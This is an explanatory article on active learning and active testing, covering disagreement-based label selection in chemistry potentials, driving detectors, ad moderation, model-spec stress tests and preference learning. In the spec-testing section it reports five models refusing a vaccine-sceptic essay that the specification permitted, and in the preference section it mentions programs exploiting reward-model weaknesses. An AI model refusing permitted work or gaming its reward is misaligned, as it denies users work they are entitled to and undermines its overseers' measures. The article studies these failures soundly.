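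Semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording, did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong, the question is unlikely to be selected and therefore has a very large weight, as in the last row of the table above. Such mismatches were common enough to cancel the benefit of choosing questions this way.

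Their remedy is to sort the questions into five groups by the surrogate's semantic entropy and sample at random within each group. Questions on which the surrogate always gives the same answer form a group of their own. The number of labels for a group is proportional to

group size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where p is the surrogate's average self-consistency in that group. Suppose, with only two groups for simplicity, that the surrogate is fully consistent on 600 questions and has an average self-consistency of 0.6 on the other 400. Out of 100 labels, the formula assigns 48 to the first group and 52 to the second. Without the constant 0.75, the first group would get almost none, and any errors hidden there would go unmeasured. With it, each label in the first group represents about 12 questions, so no single label can dominate the estimate.

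This version was consistently more accurate than random choice, though the savings were moderate:

| Benchmark | Tested model | Random labels | Chosen labels for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5, 9B | 200 | 144 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5, 4B | 340 | 266 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 |
| MMBench (images and text) | Qwen 3 VL, 4B | 80 | 68 |

The average saving was 22.9%. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can extract and compare with a key, so we don't yet know whether the method also works for essays or advice. The method also needs a surrogate that is much cheaper to run than the tested model but has difficulty with roughly the same questions.

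## The full loop in working systems

Active testing only measures a model's errors. In most working systems, developers also retrain the model on the new labels and repeat the cycle. The gain over labelling random inputs is often unclear, because many teams compare their system with an older model or with experts' choices instead.

### Simulated molecules and metals

To simulate how atoms move, chemists need the energy of each arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximation from quantum mechanics, computes both fairly accurately but slowly. A neural network trained on DFT results is much faster, but it can fail on arrangements unlike those in its training data. The loop suits this problem because DFT can serve as the oracle at any time, without a human annotator.

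In *Less is more*, Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018) built a model of this kind, called ANI-1x, for organic molecules. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of five networks' energy predictions, divided by the square root of the number of atoms so that one threshold could work for both small and large molecules. In one part of the loop, the program used the networks to simulate a molecule as it was slowly heated, and stopped the simulation once their predictions disagreed too much. DFT then computed the energy of the final arrangement of atoms, and both the arrangement and its energy were added to the training data.

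They set the threshold to catch 98% of the large errors, defined as more than 1.5 kilocalories per mole after the same adjustment for size. For 1,000 test structures, their percentages imply these counts:

| | Large error | No large error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 255 | 325 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 415 |

Catching nearly all the large errors meant flagging 58% of the structures. The table also overstates how well the signal works, because it counts a large error whenever any one of the five networks makes one, and networks that disagree widely can't all be close to the truth. The error of the networks' average prediction is a fairer test. It was typically 7.4 kilocalories per mole on the flagged structures and 1.5 on the rest, so the signal worked well at this stage.

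The final training set had 5.5 million structures. The previous model, ANI-1, was trained on 22 million randomly sampled ones and was much less accurate on the paper's benchmarks. The committee accounts for only part of this improvement, because the researchers added new sources of molecules partway through, such as amino acids and pairs of small molecules, and the error on several benchmarks dropped sharply at that point. An intermediate version is better evidence that the committee's signal is useful. It had sampled only 1.8 million structures, from smaller molecules than ANI-1 was trained on, and it matched or beat ANI-1 on most measures. However, its starting set was selected from ANI-1's data using existing labels, so it depended on more than 1.8 million labels.

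DP-GEN, a similar loop for materials, uses disagreement about forces. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation*, applied it to aluminium, magnesium and their alloys. They trained four networks that differed only in their initial weights. They scored each arrangement of atoms by the networks' largest disagreement about the force on any one atom, because an average over all atoms could hide a failure in one place. The loop explored about 650 million arrangements and labelled about 29,000 of them (0.0044%) with DFT. It selected only arrangements whose disagreement fell within a set range, and skipped those above it, presumably because they were too distorted to be useful.

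Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the new model with an older formula that experts had tuned to measurements, not with networks trained on random arrangements. The new model gave a diffusion rate of 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for atoms in liquid aluminium, close to the measured 7.2 to 7.9, while the older formula gave 0.4. But the new model gave 0.79 electronvolts for the energy needed to create a vacancy (a missing atom) in an aluminium crystal, while DFT and the older formula both gave 0.67. The training data did not explicitly include crystals with missing atoms, and the loop did not correct this 18% error.

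Zhang, Lin and colleagues warn that high disagreement is enough to show that a prediction is poor, but models can also agree on a poor one, so users should always run separate tests before exploring new physics. The method is still in use, for example in *Nitrogen vacancy cluster-mediated ferroelectric domain growth in wurtzite AlN* (2026), a study of aluminium nitride.

### Committees that agree about the wrong forces

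Recent tests show that this warning was justified. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built ensembles of 100 networks for carbon in four ways: resampled data, dropout, different initial weights, and snapshots from a single training run. They then computed the energy of three carbon crystals stretched or compressed by up to 10%.

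For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the natural spacing, but farther from it the disagreement often grew too slowly to reflect the rising error. The results for diamond were worse, with most of the DFT values more than one standard deviation from the ensemble's average. When the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, and the disagreement stayed low. The training data included 759 arrangements of diamond, but these barely overlapped with the ones in the test. An active learning loop that relied on this disagreement would probably not have selected the structures where new calculations were most needed.

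Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested a committee of four networks on 3.76 million molecules. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.229. They counted a prediction as unreliable if its error exceeded 1.64 kilocalories per mole, as 40% did. Flagging the half of the molecules with the most disagreement as unreliable classified 57.6% of them correctly, less than the 60% from calling every prediction reliable.

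That comparison makes the signal look worse than it is, since calling everything reliable finds no errors at all. For 1,000 molecules, the percentages imply:

| | Unreliable | Reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 238 | 262 |
| Not flagged | 162 | 338 |

A random sample of 500 molecules would contain 200 unreliable predictions, so selecting by disagreement finds 19% more. The gain is real but small for the computation needed to run four networks. Mehdi and colleagues did better with a small classifier that used one network's internal features to predict whether that network's answer was reliable. The classifier was right for 71.6% of the molecules. Because it was trained on predictions whose errors were already known, it may do worse on new kinds of molecules.

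Part of the weakness may come from measuring disagreement about energy. On a standard set of small molecules, Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, also found that disagreement about energy tracked errors poorly and disagreement about forces did substantially better. Large errors with low disagreement were still rare for some committees. In one design, they became more common when the members' training sets overlapped, as would be expected if the members then learned the same mistakes.

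*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) instead builds an ensemble whose spread is meant to cover errors caused by the limits of the model family. The paper reports that this spread closely matched the distribution of test errors.

### Cyclists at night

Cars record far more images than people can label, and most of the images show nothing new. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that NVIDIA built to choose which images to label. Several object detectors run on each image, and the system scores the image by the highest BALD score at any position in it. Human annotators then draw a box around every object in the selected images.

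In the first experiment, the researchers started with 100,000 random images and added 200,000 in each round, chosen either at random or by disagreement. The table gives the detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training images | Random choice | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7 | 70.9 |
| 500,000 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| All 850,000 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

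The 300,000 chosen images produced a better detector than the whole collection. Adding more images then made it worse, probably because the difficult scenes became a smaller share of the training data. Another version of the system could reselect images it had already used, so difficult ones appeared several times. This raised the precision to 73.2 with only 402,000 different images. Some of that gain must come from repeating difficult images, which requires no new labels, but the experiments did not include repetition without active learning.

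Counting images also understates the labelling work. In a related comparison, annotators had to draw 29% more boxes on the images chosen by disagreement than on the random ones (4.77 million against 3.70 million). Precision depended on the source of the disagreement. It was 75.3 with separately trained detectors, 73.4 with random choice and 72.0 with a committee made with dropout.

The second experiment was closer to real use. The existing detector had seen few pedestrians and cyclists at night, so eight detectors searched two million night-time images and selected 19,000. Human experts selected the same number by hand. The researchers trained a new detector on each selection, together with the old data, and measured the improvement over the existing one:

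| Test images | Object | Gain with experts' choice | Gain with committee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | Bicycle | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| From both selections | Person | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| From the experts' selection only | Bicycle | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| From the experts' selection only | Person | 1.3% | 1.4% |

(The paper's text gives 1.1% instead of 0.7% for the experts' gain on people.)

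The size of the committee's lead depends on the test set. The first set includes images that the committee selected, which favours a detector trained on similar ones. On the experts' images alone, the lead shrinks from 4.6 to 0.9 points for bicycles and almost disappears for people. This test favours the experts, so the committee's result is still impressive, especially as it needed no manual searching. Neither test measures how well the detectors do on ordinary night-time images. Measuring that would require a random sample from the two million.

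The team's older test set of 33,000 images would not have shown the weakness at night or the improvement either, because both new detectors did about as well on it as the existing one.

### Advertisements that break the rules

Google Research (2025) announced in August that better labels could reduce the training data for a classifier by a factor of up to 10,000. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a summary on a personal website, describes the loop Google used to detect unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large pool of ads. A program then groups similar ads and looks for places where those labelled harmful overlap with those labelled harmless. Human experts label these confusing cases, and the developers retrain the model and repeat the process.

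The loop tracks how well the model and the experts agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This matters when harmful ads are rare. If 5% of ads are harmful and a model flags a random 5%, it agrees with a perfect expert on 90.5% of the ads, but its kappa is 0. A model that agrees on 95% has a kappa of only 0.47.

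According to the summary, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, roughly 220 to 400 times fewer, and the model did as well as before or better. But both the choice of ads and the labellers changed, so we can't tell how much the signal contributed without a comparison in which experts labelled a few hundred random ads. Random selection would be a weak baseline if harmful ads are rare. At a rate of 5%, for example, 400 random ads would include only about 20 harmful ones.

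The signal also fails when the model labels every ad for a new kind of fraud as harmless. Harmful and harmless labels then don't overlap, so the system doesn't send those ads to an expert.

Google's overall ad-safety figures have a similar limitation. Channels TV's *Google Says AI Helped It Thwart Billions Of 'Bad Ads'* (2026) reports that Google blocked or removed 8.2 billion ads in a year and caught more than 99% of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them. That percentage can include only violations that someone eventually discovered. *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an outside check in which researchers ran 188,000 ads through Gemma, an open Google model, and found thousands of problematic ones that had passed moderation. This finding is compatible with the 99% figure, because 1% of 8.2 billion is 82 million. But only a check independent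 of Google's filters could reveal ads that those filters had missed.

### Gaps in written rules

The loop can also correct a document instead of a model. Developers train language models using *specifications*, documents that describe how a model should behave. If two rules conflict or a rule is vague, models trained on the same specification may resolve the problem differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a project involving Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, used such disagreements to look for flaws in OpenAI's published specification.

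Researchers took pairs of values, such as business optimisation and following the user's instructions, and had language models write requests that bring the two into conflict. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 400,000 of these requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across the twelve models, using whichever of the two values had the larger standard deviation.

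Three language models then served as the oracle. They read the specification and judged by majority vote whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. The table is based on 1,000 requests of each kind, and an answer fails if the judges find it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
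| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most useful for finding flaws in the document. If five models give very different answers and none complies with it, perhaps no answer can. In one case, a request could have served either legitimate research or harm, so helping would have broken the safety rules and refusing would have broken the rule to assume good intentions. Among 1,000 requests with high disagreement, a reviewer would find about 51 where all five models failed, compared with 11 among 1,000 random requests. Even the random requests were written to create conflicts, so the 1.1% rate does not apply to ordinary use.

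Some failures produced no disagreement. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the specification's rule that no topic is off limits. It is debatable whether the refusals or the rule should change, but a search for disagreement would have missed the conflict. All five models failed on 0.7% of requests with low disagreement, compared with 9.7% of those with the highest disagreement.

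Disagreement also exposed rules that were too loose to be useful. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges rated all the answers as compliant, so the specification gave no reason to prefer the helpful ones.

### Asking people what they prefer

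Preferences are a harder case because the oracle is a person's opinion. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots without access to a score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better behaviour. A reward model trained on these choices then supplied the score.

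To choose the questions, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the answers. They generated many pairs of clips and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per answer, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The programs learned most of the tasks with feedback on less than 1% of their behaviour.

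The choice of questions explains little of this, because in some tasks it made the results worse than leaving it out. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of each answer directly. One possible reason for the poor results is that reward models can disagree simply because two clips are about equally good. The person's answer is then close to random and gives the models little information.

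The benefit of active selection can also depend on how much feedback the models start with. In a simulated running task in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), choosing comparisons by disagreement gave a score of 41.6, against 34.2 for choosing them at random, when the models had started with 50 random comparisons. The advantage was smaller when they had started with 25 or 100. The paper suggests that 25 comparisons are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough for a good reward model without further selection. The language models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by contrast, gained little or nothing from active selection.

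An ensemble can also create the options that a person compares. *EnQuery* (2024) uses an ensemble of policies to generate different routes for a mobile robot. Its baseline uses a single policy and gets variety by randomly changing the positions of the robot, the goal and the obstacles.

A robot could also stop and ask for help when the policies in an ensemble disagree. If half the policies steer left around a pedestrian and half steer right, a person can decide. But if all the policies learned from demonstrations in buildings without glass doors, they may all steer straight into a glass door, and the robot would not ask for help.

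### When the oracle is wrong

The labels in the loop contain whatever errors their source makes. ANI-1x learned from one version of DFT, and Smith and colleagues computed most of their test values with the same version, which omits a correction for dispersion, a weak attraction between molecules. They argue that this is fair because the correction is a separate term that users can add afterwards. Still, a perfect score on such a test would show only that the networks reproduce this version of DFT. Where DFT is wrong, the networks learn the error, their disagreement falls, and the prediction counts as correct on the test.

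The specification study had a less reliable oracle. Pairs of its three judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers, and kappa for all three was 0.42, which is moderate at best. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models under test, so it helped judge its own answers. If o3 misinterpreted a rule when answering, it could easily make the same mistake when judging.

The results depend on how the judges' verdicts are combined. With a majority vote, all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement. When an objection from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined the conflicting verdicts and found that most came from different readings of the rules, not from oversights. The judges' disagreement can therefore help find vague wording, but it also makes the failure rates very uncertain.

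Human labels also vary, as Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks*, which studies how to divide a budget between more items and more raters per item. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time. But inputs selected because they confuse the model may also confuse people. If each rater is right on only 60% of those inputs, a majority of three is right on 64.8%, so tripling the cost adds less than five percentage points. The loop can therefore collect its least reliable labels on the inputs where good labels matter most.

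Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the reward model gives clip A a probability p of being preferred, the training procedure uses

0.9p + 0.05

Suppose the model is almost certain that A is better (p = 0.99995), but a tired contractor picks B. Without the correction, this one answer adds a loss of 10 nats, which could distort the reward model considerably. The correction reduces the loss to 3 nats.

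This helps with random slips but not with errors that people share. If the camera angle makes a robot hand appear to hold a cup that it isn't touching, nearly everyone will choose the wrong clip. More answers would then make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

### How retraining changes the signal

The ensemble disagreement that guides the loop shrinks as the loop succeeds. Smith and colleagues found that their five networks agreed more as each round made them more accurate, and they took this as a sign that the networks had learned enough chemistry. That interpretation is reasonable if errors on independent tests fall too. Agreement alone could also mean that the networks had come to share their remaining errors.

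Lower disagreement also makes an old threshold unreliable, as it does in larger models. If typical bad predictions had a disagreement score of 0.4 before retraining and 0.2 afterwards, a threshold of 0.23 no longer catches them. Developers need to check the threshold against new labels after retraining.

The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Smith and colleagues measured how well disagreement detected errors before the loop began, when the networks still had large gaps. Mehdi and colleagues tested a finished model and found that disagreement was a much weaker signal of error. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks and counted errors differently. But we would expect this difference if a loop first removes the errors that cause disagreement and leaves the rest.

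When the model also controls what happens next, retraining it changes its later inputs. Christiano and colleagues' programs behaved differently after each update and could reach situations that no one had judged. Labels collected only at the start would therefore have described behaviour that the programs no longer showed. Collecting labels throughout training improved the results and kept the programs from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

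Tests can lose their independence in the same way. Smith and colleagues used five of their six benchmarks during the loop to check new versions of the model, and they repeated the search until the results stopped improving. The sixth benchmark, which they kept out of the loop, consists of arrangements from simulations run with ANI-1x itself. DFT supplied the correct forces, so the test can reveal errors on arrangements that those simulations reached. If an error in the model kept a simulation away from an arrangement that a real molecule would reach, the test does not include that arrangement.

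A random audit avoids this problem if the developers sample from the inputs the system receives in use, not from those the model selected or generated. They also have to keep the sample's labels out of training. Once the model has been trained on them, the developers can no longer use them to measure how often it is wrong on new inputs, so they need a new sample for the next round.
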